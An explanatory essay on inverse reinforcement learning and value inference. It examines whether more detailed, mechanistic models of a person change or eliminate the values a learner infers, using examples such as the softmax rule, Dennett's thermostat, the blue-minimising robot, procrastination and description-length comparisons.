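# Does a more detailed model of humans change or lose the values a learner infers?

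## Inferring values from behaviour, and the levels at which a person can be described

Value inference means working out what a person values from evidence such as behaviour, speech or brain data. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey two traditions of value inference in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists infer preferences from choices to predict how people would respond to a policy with no close precedent, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars. AI researchers infer values because a designer often cannot write down what a machine should aim for. Scrambling an egg, for example, has no built-in score as chess does. Values are latent variables, meaning that they appear in the model but never in the data, so every conclusion about what somebody wants rests on an assumed link between wanting and doing.

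A model linking a person's behaviour to their values can be crude or detailed. A crude model treats the person as a rational chooser who sometimes makes mistakes. A better one adds habits and reflexes, and in principle we could continue adding detail down to the level of neurons and particles. The values a learner infers with the crude model may change or disappear as the model becomes more detailed.

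### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer gives a program a reward function, which scores states or actions, and the program finds behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. In an early paper on IRL, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal.

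The set-up has three known parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the person can take, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans use the example of a car, where the states are its possible positions and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition function describes how the car moves in response. The learner is given all this and a record of what an expert driver did in each state, but not the reward function.

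A short record fits many reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), therefore asked for a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. If $D$ is the record of states and actions $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$, then

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The learner starts with a prior $P(R)$, the probability it assigns to each reward function before seeing any behaviour. It multiplies this by the probability that a person with reward function $R$ would have taken each recorded action. This raises the relative probability of reward functions that make the observed behaviour likely. The probabilities can be multiplied this way because Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the person follows a fixed policy, so each choice depends only on the current state.

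IRL works at scale for narrow purposes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### The softmax rule

The formula needs a value for $P(a \mid s, R)$, the chance that someone with reward function $R$ takes action $a$. If the learner assumed perfect choice, one slip of the hand would give the true reward function a probability of zero. Most work uses the softmax rule instead, also called the Boltzmann rule:

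$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The number $\beta$, often called the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the person picks better options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains that the person picks at random when $\beta$ is zero and always picks the best option in the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity. The rule is still standard. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a Bayesian method that can learn from raw pixels.

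Suppose a woman can take a strawberry or a biscuit, and the strawberry is worth 2 units more to her. With $\beta = 1$, the rule gives a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88 per cent, that she takes the strawberry. Now suppose a learner doesn't know her preferences and finds two hypotheses equally plausible, that she values the strawberry 2 units more and that she does not care which she gets. It then sees her take the strawberry three times in a row. The probability of this is about 0.68 under the first hypothesis and 0.125 under the second, so the learner becomes about 85 per cent confident that she prefers strawberries. If it had assumed $\beta = 0.5$, the same three choices would have made it only 76 per cent confident.

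Longer observation does not remove this dependence. Say the learner has watched her for years and seen her take the strawberry 88 per cent of the time. Under the softmax rule, the natural logarithm of the odds equals $\beta$ times the difference in value, and the logarithm of 88 to 12 is about 2. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ infers that the strawberry is worth 2 units more. One that assumes $\beta = 4$ infers half a unit, and one that assumes $\beta = 0.5$ infers 4 units. All three predict her choices equally well. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, show the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a great deal at stake. They fix the overall size of the rewards by convention and then recover the relative sizes.

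The convention does no harm when the question is whether she prefers strawberries, but it matters when a learner has to weigh her preference against another person's, or when the noise in her choices varies. If she chooses carelessly in the evenings, a learner that assumes one $\beta$ for the whole day will infer that she cares less about food in the evenings.

Her record of choices also fits two interpretations of the noise. Ramachandran and Amir's model, as Rawat and Rust read it, treats the 12 per cent of choices that were biscuits as errors. Economists using the same formula usually assume that the person always chooses optimally but responds to passing preferences that the observer cannot see. An assistant trying to please her would bring strawberries every day if the biscuits were errors, but would sometimes do better to bring a biscuit if they reflected passing preferences.

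### Why a behavioural model is always needed

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses "behavioural model" to mean the assumed rule that links a person's values to their actions. Examples include the softmax rule and perfect optimality. Every IRL method contains such a rule, whether or not its designer thought carefully about it.

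Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why inferring a person's values from behaviour requires assumptions about how that person plans. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce that behaviour regardless of the reward. A less artificial example is a person who skilfully pursues what she wants. She behaves identically to a person with exactly opposite wants who makes every decision as badly as possible. Most people would dismiss the second description at once, but they would be relying on their assumptions about human planning, since the behaviour is the same in both cases.

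The rule also has to cover what the person believes and what options she has. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes this person knew it was closed will infer that they like walks. In travel research, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare. Skalse and Abate say that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Any model a learner uses in practice will therefore be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches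 the real process.

### Imitation and ambitious value learning

A learner does not always need to infer a person's true preferences. Imitation learning trains a program to do what the person did in each state, without assuming anything about what the person wanted. Skalse and Abate point out that even when engineers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a step towards imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the true ones as long as they help the program imitate the person.

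Copying behaviour can fail when circumstances change. *Human irrationality* (2021) mentions new environments and robots that move differently from the person who gave the demonstration. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a four-legged artificial "ant". An ant trained to match the demonstrated behaviour failed completely, while one trained on a separately recovered reward function learned to crawl.

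A reward function can fit past behaviour perfectly and still be the wrong one. Rawat and Rust note that one can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The fit is then exact, but the "reward" only restates the behaviour. Or suppose a woman goes out for coffee. One reward function gives her points for drinking the coffee. Another gives her points for pushing the café door and takes them away once she is inside. With suitable discounting, both predict the same behaviour as long as the door opens. If the door is locked, the second predicts that she will keep pushing it. Observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity if the behavioural model is correct. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe is worse, because observing more environments may not remove it.

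Getting the reward right matters most in ambitious value learning. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines it as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, for an AI system to maximise. The aim is a system that pursues people's values more capably than they can themselves, whereas imitation would at best match human performance. Such a system must distinguish a person's aims from her mistakes, because if it takes a mistake for a goal, it will pursue that goal more capably than she did. Shah defines the proposal assuming unlimited computing power and data, and even then he considers it difficult and probably the wrong target.

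A capable system would also create situations in which nobody has yet had a chance to show a preference. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. He thinks a learner could infer this from other things he values, such as his health, because people want many things as means to others. The learner would need a model of why a person wants something, which a list of scores for outcomes does not provide.

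### Levels of description

All these methods describe a person as someone who wants things and acts on beliefs. That is a choice of level of description, meaning the vocabulary and amount of detail used to describe a system. When the woman reaches for a strawberry, one can say that she wants it and believes it is ripe. One could also call the reach a habit, something she does when the bowl is on the table at four o'clock. These two descriptions lead to different predictions for a day when she has just eaten, since a habit may continue without the appetite. A physiologist would talk about activity in the visual and motor areas of her brain, signals down the spinal cord and contracting muscle. At the finest level of detail, there are only particles moving according to physical law, and neither "hand" nor "strawberry" is a basic term.

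The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting what a system will do, which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains with quotations from his chapter "True Believers". Someone taking the physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as with a rock sliding down a slope. Someone taking the design stance ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will work as designed. People usually predict their computers' behaviour well this way, but the predictions fail in conditions the computer wasn't designed for, such as immersion in liquid helium.

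The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett begins with "the ideal of perfect rationality" and revises downward as needed. The softmax rule similarly starts from optimal choice and uses $\beta$ to allow for departures from it, so IRL amounts to a numerical form of the intentional stance. Philosophers disagree about whether the beliefs and desires assigned this way are real features of a person, but one can use the stance without settling that.

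Stances and levels do not correspond exactly. Desires belong to the intentional stance and particles to the physical stance, but a habit or a neural circuit is usually best described from the design stance, because it is more useful to ask what it does.

In IRL the designer fixes the level of description before any inference starts, by deciding what counts as a state and what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a learner that watches video of two pilots in a cockpit. Someone attacks one of them, and he hits back by reflex. The blow might be an action that reveals something about his values, or only a movement of his arm. Software that labels actions in video will assume one or the other. The learner cannot correct that assumption from the footage, because the footage does not show the mental processes that came before the blow.

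### The best predictive model and the model of what people want

A learner whose only task is prediction need not describe people at the level its designer chose. Its best predictive model, which some authors call its native ontology, uses whatever vocabulary yields the fewest errors. This model is separate from the one in which the learner represents what people want, even if one machine holds both. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows exactly what the person will do in every state, so further observation can teach it nothing. Even then, the person's reward function remains as undetermined as before.

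Adding a rule that the woman has desires to the machine's most accurate model of the world may not be enough to join the two models. She wants to eat a strawberry, and "eat" and "strawberry" belong to the same human-scale vocabulary as "want". A model written in terms of molecules may have no single item that corresponds to either. The second model therefore has to include her surroundings as well as her, and describe them by what she could do with them. It must also connect to the machine's planning, or the machine could represent her wishes correctly and act without regard to them. Training for predictive accuracy alone would not produce this second model, because accuracy is the standard that selects the first.

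## The argument that a detailed enough model of a person contains no values

A learner that keeps improving its best predictive model of a person may end up with a model that contains no values. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, have set out this worry in online essays and discussions. It rests on four premises:

1. Each simple account of what a person wants fails in some environments.
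2. Repairing the account makes it more mechanical.
3. The most mechanical account has no term for wanting.
4. Predictive success alone gives no reason to stop at an earlier account.

If all four are true, a learner that only improves its predictions has no stable value to find, because it will later replace the account on which its current inferences depend. A more mechanical account describes what a system's parts do and what causes them to do it, with less mention of the system's goals. The conclusion applies only to learners that aim solely at prediction. People might still have values, and a learner with some further aim might still find them.

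### The thermostat

A simple thermostat has one temperature sensor, one set point and one output, which turns on the furnace when the sensor reads below the set point. From the intentional stance, a thermostat set to 20 degrees wants the whole house at 20 degrees. That description fits its behavior well through an ordinary winter. But if somebody blocks the upstairs vents, an agent that wanted the whole house at 20 degrees would try to unblock them. The thermostat instead turns the furnace off as soon as the downstairs is warm, as if it wanted only the downstairs at 20 degrees.

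If someone holds a candle near a thermostat's sensor, the furnace stays off while the downstairs gets cold, so the thermostat now seems to want a warm sensor rather than a warm downstairs. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that the same control mechanism, attached to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. In all these cases, the output signal rises when the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial. One can still say the mechanism "wants" this, but the word no longer helps to predict anything.

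All four premises hold for the thermostat. The simple account predicted wrongly when the vents were shut, and each correction replaced a fact about the house with a fact about the device. The final account predicts at least as well as the earlier ones in every case, without assuming that the thermostat wants anything.

Dennett uses the thermostat to argue that richer systems allow fewer interpretations. He imagines giving it an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the same internal structure could do fewer other jobs, until in practice only one interpretation of its states remains. A device like this might notice the blocked vents and call someone. If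 it didn't, the obvious explanation would be that it had not noticed them, which is a claim about its beliefs, not its voltages. Dennett thinks that radically different but equally good interpretations are a negligible problem in practice for human beings, though he allows that there may be no clear answer when people deceive themselves.

### Fresh fruit, crisps and heroin

We can try the same steps on a person. In the environment in which humans evolved, a woman eats fresh fruit and vegetables whenever she can, and a learner infers that she wants fresh fruit and vegetables. Then crisps become available and she eats those instead. The learner had predicted that she would leave them alone, so it has to revise its account. "She wants things that taste good" explains her choices in both environments, because the things that tasted good in the first were mostly fresh, while crisps taste good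 without being fresh.

Now someone injects her with heroin, and she begins to act like a person who wants more heroin. An account based on taste cannot predict this, because the drug bypasses her senses and acts directly on her brain. A learner could predict it from anatomy and chemistry, so it has to revise its account to include them.

If we say that the first account was wrong and she wanted good taste all along, we could equally say at the next step that she wanted a certain chemical state of her brain all along, and that taste was only a means to it. Few people would accept that about themselves. Anyone who accepts the first revision but rejects the second needs a reason, and there is none in the record of her behaviour.

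In the move from fruit to taste, the content of her values changes, but the finer model still assigns her some. In the move from taste to chemistry, her values are meant to disappear, because the finer model predicts her behaviour without assigning any. The two changes would cause different failures. An assistant that has switched from fruit to taste will confidently stock her kitchen with crisps. An assistant whose model of her contains only chemistry has no values to use when it plans on her behalf, and its designer would probably notice. A change of content also requires fewer assumptions than disappearance, since it could happen even if every model, however fine, kept some term for wanting.

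The heroin example is better evidence that a more detailed model changes the inferred values than that it loses them. Chemistry may explain why the craving starts and how strong it gets, but someone who craves heroin also finds a new dealer when the old one moves away, borrows money and invents excuses. The easiest way to predict this behavior is to suppose that she wants the drug. A model can leave out that want only if it is detailed enough to predict the excuses from her neurons.

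### The blue-minimising robot

The writer Scott Alexander described a more purposeful-looking machine in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). The robot rolls forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser at anything whose blue component passes a threshold. An observer would conclude that its purpose is to destroy blue objects, and might guess that surgeons built it to kill cancer cells marked with blue dye.

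Alexander imagines the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. The robot instead leaves the projector alone and fires through the hologram every time it enters the room. Giving it human-level intelligence in a side module and teaching it how projectors work would not change this, because its program would still make it fire at whatever registers as blue. Alexander then imagines putting a colour-reversing lens over the camera, so that yellow objects register as blue. The robot does not resist, although it would fire at the person fitting the lens if they were wearing blue. Afterwards it shoots yellow objects.

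One could still describe the robot as having a goal by adding exceptions, so that it minimises whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, where a formula fits every known point but doesn't help predict the next one. The robot's program fits in a short paragraph and already specifies what it does in every case. Any goal belonged to the people who built the robot, and Alexander concludes that it was a mistake to attribute one to the robot itself. He calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

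The robot is good evidence that repairs to a goal can become mechanical, because the patched goal is more awkward to state than the program. But Alexander wrote a short program for the robot, and nobody can state a person's program in a paragraph.

In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai proposed a robot with the same behaviour but a different design. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and has a utility function that counts blue cells as bad. Reading this robot's code would therefore reveal a value that its behaviour had left in doubt. Whether a mechanical account includes a term for what the agent wants depends on the mechanism, so for people the answer must come partly from research on the brain.

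Even so, Dai asked what this robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. Its utility function is explicit but has no clear meaning in a better description of the world. A person's values could have the same problem if she states them in terms that do not appear in physics.

At the level of particles, even the robot's utility function is no longer a basic term. That need not be a problem, because a physicist can calculate a room's temperature from the positions and speeds of its molecules, even though temperature isn't on that list. But there is no agreed formula for calculating wants from particles, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that a formula based on behaviour alone would need assumptions about how people plan. The third premise is therefore true of the basic terms of physics, but it doesn't settle whether wants are real.

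### Wants that survive a change of environment

Simple accounts of what people want fail in some situations. For example, no list of desires will predict what someone does after a severe head injury. But the first premise matters only if the failures occur in situations that a learner will encounter. Even then, a failure may show only that the learner guessed wrong about what the person wanted, and that a better guess would have predicted the person's behavior.

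In a follow-up essay, *To What Degree Do We Have Goals* (2011), Alexander looks for wants that survive this argument. He cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the blue-minimising robot does not steer the world towards any particular outcome when the context changes. Alexander then considers himself on a diet, with a cookie in front of him. He has an urge to eat it, but if there were only a red button that would teleport a cookie into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press the button. He would happily press a green button that removed the urge. If someone took the cookie away and he forgot about it, he would not be upset later. He concludes that he has an urge to eat the cookie but no preference for eating it.

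By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that removed the wish. He would also be angry if someone distracted him and made him miss the application deadline. If people have many wants like this, a learner could find something that stays the same while habits and urges change. These are thought experiments, though, and Alexander admits that even sincere preferences have a limited influence on behaviour. For example, many people who believe that helping others is the most important thing give away much less than half their income.

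Stability is also not enough to make something a value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about his health, or may think he would relapse whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across many hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, and that standard IRL would not learn his true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations. People use their experience of addiction to tell it from enjoyment, and that experience is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

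Experiments that observe the same people in several contexts can show how often their wants persist from one context to another, but not which of the persistent wants are values.

### Whether every repair is mechanical

A comment in the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out that a model that has to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations should mirror the causes of that behaviour as closely as possible. This is a general reason to expect repairs to add mechanism. A rule that only summarises past behaviour can fail once the causes produce behaviour that doesn't fit it. The fruit-eater's model failed in this way because it was based on freshness, while the fruit-eater chose by taste.

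But adding mechanism to a model does not always weaken the case for a value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who keeps forgetting their laptop passwords and having to reset them. A learner with no model of forgetting might infer that this person intends to keep resetting passwords. Adding a model of memory makes the account more mechanical, but it also leads to the more sensible conclusion that the person wants to log in and has forgotten the password.

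The second premise therefore has a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, repairs tend to add mechanism around a person's wants, and most of the examples support this. In the strong version, the added mechanism eventually replaces the wants. That is true of the thermostat and the blue-minimising robot, but both are so simple that a short mechanical rule covers everything they do. To test the strong version on people, researchers would need to fit increasingly detailed models to human choices and see whether the best models still contain a term for value.

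### Whether prediction gives a reason to stop

People usually explain behavior by wants, rather than by the mechanism underneath, because they cannot do better. Alexander's example is playing the strategy game *Civilization IV* against the computer. Even if he understood its source code, he could not calculate its next move by hand in a reasonable time. But he knows that capturing cities helps it win, so he expects it to attack an undefended city on the border. He predicts politicians the same way, without knowing the state of their brains.

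A much more capable learner might not need this shortcut. Dennett discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict Wall Street particle by particle without attributing beliefs to anyone. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss real patterns in human behaviour, but he does not deny that their predictions would succeed. One alignment researcher has argued that, in practice, humans can predict behaviour as complex as building models of people only by attributing goals to people, but allowed that an AI might be able to predict it without doing so.

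The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason to keep explanations in terms of wants even when deeper ones are available. Suppose we expect an animal to "go after that rabbit somehow". It might run, dig or wait, and each episode has its own mechanical explanation, which may be the better one for that episode. The want adds a single explanation that covers all the episodes. This reason doesn't apply to a thermostat, because the same mechanism explains every time it closes the switch.

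Someone who wants to understand the animal has a reason to stop at a unified explanation. A learner that aims only for accuracy can use all the separate mechanical explanations without predicting any worse. Bennett's condition is therefore compatible with the fourth premise, which is only about predictive success. But most real learners have limited memory and computing power, so the premise is much less secure for them if models that use wants take less memory and computation to run.

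### The reflex

The pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex shows how a model could lose a person's values one movement at a time. A learner that counts the blow as an action may infer that he values hurting the attacker or protecting himself, but it infers nothing about his values if it counts the blow as a bodily movement. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that philosophers and neuroscientists might investigate whether the blow was an action by looking at the mental processes that came before it.

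One possible criterion is whether a decision depends on how it would affect the future. A commenter argued on this basis that Alexander's robot is not pursuing goals. By the same criterion, if the pilot would still have struck when striking could achieve nothing, the blow is like the robot's shot at the hologram and is poor evidence of what he wants. He may still value his safety, which he can show in other ways, such as by locking the cockpit door.

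Reclassifying one reflex as a movement removes a piece of evidence about his values but leaves the values unchanged. But a finer model may also treat his habits as movements, and then his deliberate choices, since these have causes in the brain too. A learner that only predicts has no criterion for where to stop. A person would probably draw the line where behaviour stops responding to reasons, which is a sensible criterion but a different one from accuracy.

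### Four similar problems

A person's values sometimes change. The woman who likes strawberries may stop liking them, and a learner that keeps the same behavioural model will infer different values from her new choices. In the argument about detail, the learner's model of her changes, while she can stay the same. Applying the cruder and the finer model to the same week of behaviour shows whether the change of model alone alters the inferred values. One model of a reluctant heroin user may assign him a desire for heroin while another treats his drug-taking as a malfunction, even though both describe the same actions. The injection example separates the two kinds of change less clearly, because heroin also changes the brain.

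A learner may also correct a factual error. Once it learns that the person walking to the closed café did not know the café was closed, it no longer infers that the person loves walks. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a learner wrongly treats an action as available to someone and infers that this person strongly values not taking it. Correcting such errors changes the inferred values, as it should, without making the description of the person more detailed.

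Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour at one level of description. For example, the woman might value drinking coffee or pushing the café door. Steinhardt and Evans treat this ambiguity as related to misspecification but distinct from it. Further observation can reduce the ambiguity, but according to the argument about detail it can also make matters worse, because the learner's current account fails in a new situation and the learner moves towards a more mechanical one.

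Finally, people can optimise a useful proxy metric so hard that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of measuring test scores when we care about education and counting steps when we care about health. In both cases, the metric is an imperfect guide to what we care about.

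*Goodhart*, an essay on AI systems that learn human values, questions whether a person's values are a fixed target. People are physical systems, so inferring their preferences requires choosing a model of them and their environment. If different models give different preferences, there may be no single standard for judging how far a proxy falls short. A flawed proxy and the lack of a single standard can also occur together, because a powerful AI system that optimises for one account of what people want will create unusual environments, where simple accounts fail.

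### Introspection and speech

Critics object that the thermostat comparison leaves out people's ability to describe their desires, reflect on them and disown them. A commenter on Alexander's robot example argued that humans care about what they "actually want" because they have additional structure that the robot lacks. If asked what they would want if their picture of the world turned out to be badly wrong, the commenter could reply, "I would like to defer to a smarter version of me". On this view, a learner should ask people such questions instead of extrapolating from what they do without thinking.

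Speech provides evidence that other behaviour does not. Dennett gives the example of someone who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. An observer could hardly infer such a specific desire from silent behaviour. But language can also make desires look more precise than they are, as in Dennett's example of a waiter who asks a customer ordering baked beans how many he wants.

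What people say may also have little connection with what they do. Another commenter imagined a blue-shooting robot that says it wants a wiser version of itself to decide what it wants, then immediately resumes shooting. People's words and actions are rarely that disconnected, but there is a gap between their stated principles and their charitable giving.

Defenders of the argument accept much of the objection. They agree that a good model of a person's desires has to include introspection and speech, and that this makes the learner's task harder. But they doubt that including them singles out one true set of values. Introspection is much better at producing sentences than at scoring every state of the world. The brain has no separate organ for introspection, so a learner has to choose how to divide a person's thinking into parts before it can consult the part that supposedly knows her values.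 A model could also represent her desires through several components that sometimes conflict. It might then reproduce everything she says about her desires, although no single component stands for a desire.

This reply works well for a learner that only predicts. Suppose the woman says she wishes she did not want crisps. The predictive learner treats her statement as more behaviour, which a detailed enough model could predict from her brain activity and throat muscles. Another learner might treat the statement as advice about which model of her to choose. The two could predict her equally well, so accuracy would not favour the second. Its designer would have to decide that her opinion about how to model her should count, which is the direction *Goodhart* recommends.

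## How better prediction displaces an inferred value

Most machine learning programs learn by adjusting their parameters until their predictions match the data as closely as possible. This corrects any part of a model that the data can contradict. Nobody observes a person's values directly, so training corrects the model's estimate of them only as far as that estimate affects its predictions. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, explains why a model can predict well and still be wrong about its latent (unobserved) variables.

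### Misspecified models

Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. With enough data, and under some technical conditions, training for accuracy will find that setting. For a misspecified model, it is unclear what a "correct" setting would be. If we define it as the setting that predicts best, the answer depends on which data we collect.

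His illustration is a straight line fitted to points on a curve. For the curve $y = x^2$, the best line has a slope of 1 if the points are spread evenly between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and a slope of 5 if they are spread evenly between $x = 2$ and $x = 3$. Each line fits fairly well within its own range, and more points from that range would not change its slope. This differs from overfitting, which more data would reduce. Similarly, if a learner's model of a woman is misspecified, the preferences it infers could depend on the circumstances in which it watched her, even if it watched for years.

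### Cold drinks

A model of choice usually has a hidden step. Some inputs $x$, such as the price of a drink, affect a person's utility $z$, which affects the choice $y$. The model's prediction adds up the possibilities for $z$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\,p(z \mid x).$$

Training compares only the left-hand side with the data, and many different right-hand sides give the same total. So $z$ may not be the person's utility, even if we call it "utility". Steinhardt calls assuming that the two are the same "a notational sleight of hand", and adds that the person's preferences may not fit any utility function.

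In his example, people want cold drinks on warm days, but the sales records do not include the temperature. Suppose a man buys a cold drink on 90 per cent of warm days and a hot drink on 90 per cent of cool days. If half the days are warm, he buys each kind half the time, so a learner using the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$ on these records will infer that he doesn't care which he gets. In fact he prefers the cold drink by about 2.2 units on warm days and the hot drink by the same amount on cool days.

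The missing temperature could also make the learner less certain about what he likes, or lead it to rely on something that often accompanies warm weather. If he often buys sunscreen with his cold drinks, the learner may offer him iced tea when he is buying sunscreen for a skiing holiday. Steinhardt's more serious example is the design of timber auctions. To predict how bidders would behave under new rules, a seller has to know what the timber is worth to them, and an estimate based on old bids may be inaccurate if the model behind it is wrong.

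A commenter on the essay objected that a capable learner would notice the poor fit and try other models until one fitted. For example, it would add a temperature variable, which would improve its estimate of the man's preferences. Another commenter suspected that predicting a person perfectly would require a model of every neuron in their brain. If so, the only well-specified model of a person has parameters that describe neurons. Training for accuracy would then find the true values of those parameters, none of which would be the person's preferences.

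### The procrastinator

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case in which extra psychological detail helps. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing gives her a reward $R$ that the learner has to infer. The reward shrinks very slightly with each day of delay, so an optimal agent would do the work on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day, as people often do with tasks they care about.

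Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of a woman who keeps putting off work. One assumes that she chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which she weights effort or reward $t$ days away by $1/(1+kt)$. If $k$ is 1, work that takes one unit of effort today seems to take only half a unit if she leaves it until tomorrow, so every morning she prefers to start the next day, until no days are left.

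After six days of waiting, the optimal-agent model assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to Alice than the effort of writing it. When she writes it, this model attributes the whole sequence of choices to noise, and its estimate of $R$ after nine days of observation is close to what it was before the first day. The model that allows for discounting never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. Steinhardt and Evans expect a larger gap between the models when the deadline is further away.

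An assistant using the optimal-agent model might have cancelled the paper on day six. The more detailed model is clearly better here, but Steinhardt and Evans knew which detail to add because they had made Alice a procrastinator. Both models contain $R$, so the extra detail could change the inferred value but not remove it.

### Ninety-nine dull days

A more accurate account of what someone wants does not always predict their behavior better. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but only if it has no other faults. If it wrongly predicts that she will take two days off, it gets 98 days right, one fewer than the model that has her values wrong.

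The mistake matters when a shortcut to the goal appears. The winning model predicts that she will ignore the shortcut and carry on with the boring task. An assistant relying on this model might even find her more boring tasks.

One objection is that a student's goal shows in how she works. If she cares about an exam, she will skip the chapters that aren't on it, and a model that includes the exam can predict this. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable, but they give an example from language modelling in which similar reasoning failed. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, so researchers expected models with tree structure to predict the next word better. Simpler models that treated text as a chain of words did better, perhaps because the tree matters only in uncommon sentences. A person's goals might likewise affect only a few of her actions.

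The available records make this worse. Internet services mostly hold short snapshots of many people, and their longer records cover only what people do online. A log might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she was preparing for. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to predictions closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100. But to do this, a designer needs some idea of what the student might be trying to achieve.

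### How a model without values can win

The competing models in Alice's case and the dull-task case all contain values. To see how a value could disappear, we can compare a model of a woman's goals with a model of the mechanism that produces her choices. A standard way to compare two models is by total description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to record the data using it. If a model gives a choice probability $p$, recording that choice takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so less probable choices take more bits.

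Suppose the goal model takes 20 bits to state. For every choice between two options, it gives 90 per cent to the one it expects, and it is right 90 per cent of the time. A correct prediction costs 0.15 bits and a wrong one costs 3.32, so the average is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.469 \text{ bits per choice.}$$

The mechanism model takes 500 bits to state, but it is right 99 per cent of the time and equally well calibrated, so it needs only 0.081 bits per choice. After $n$ choices, the expected totals are $20 + 0.469n$ and $500 + 0.081n$. They are equal when

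$$n = \frac{500 - 20}{0.469 - 0.081} \approx 1{,}240.$$

After 100 choices, the goal model is far ahead, at 67 bits to the mechanism model's 508. After 5,000 choices, the goal model takes 2,365 bits and the mechanism model takes 904. If the learner records 30 choices a day, the mechanism model overtakes the goal model in about six weeks. The woman hasn't changed in that time, and the goal model still predicts nine out of ten of her choices correctly.

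The switch is also abrupt. If the learner halves a model's prior probability for every extra bit needed to state it, the odds move, on average, from 100 to 1 in favour of the goal model to 100 to 1 against it within about 35 choices. An assistant that relied on whichever model was more probable could lose its account of her goals in little more than a day.

These numbers are invented, and changing them moves the crossover a long way:

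| Change to the example | Choices before the mechanism model is shorter |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,240 |
| Mechanism model takes 5,000 bits | 12,800 |
| Mechanism model takes 1 million bits | 2.6 million |
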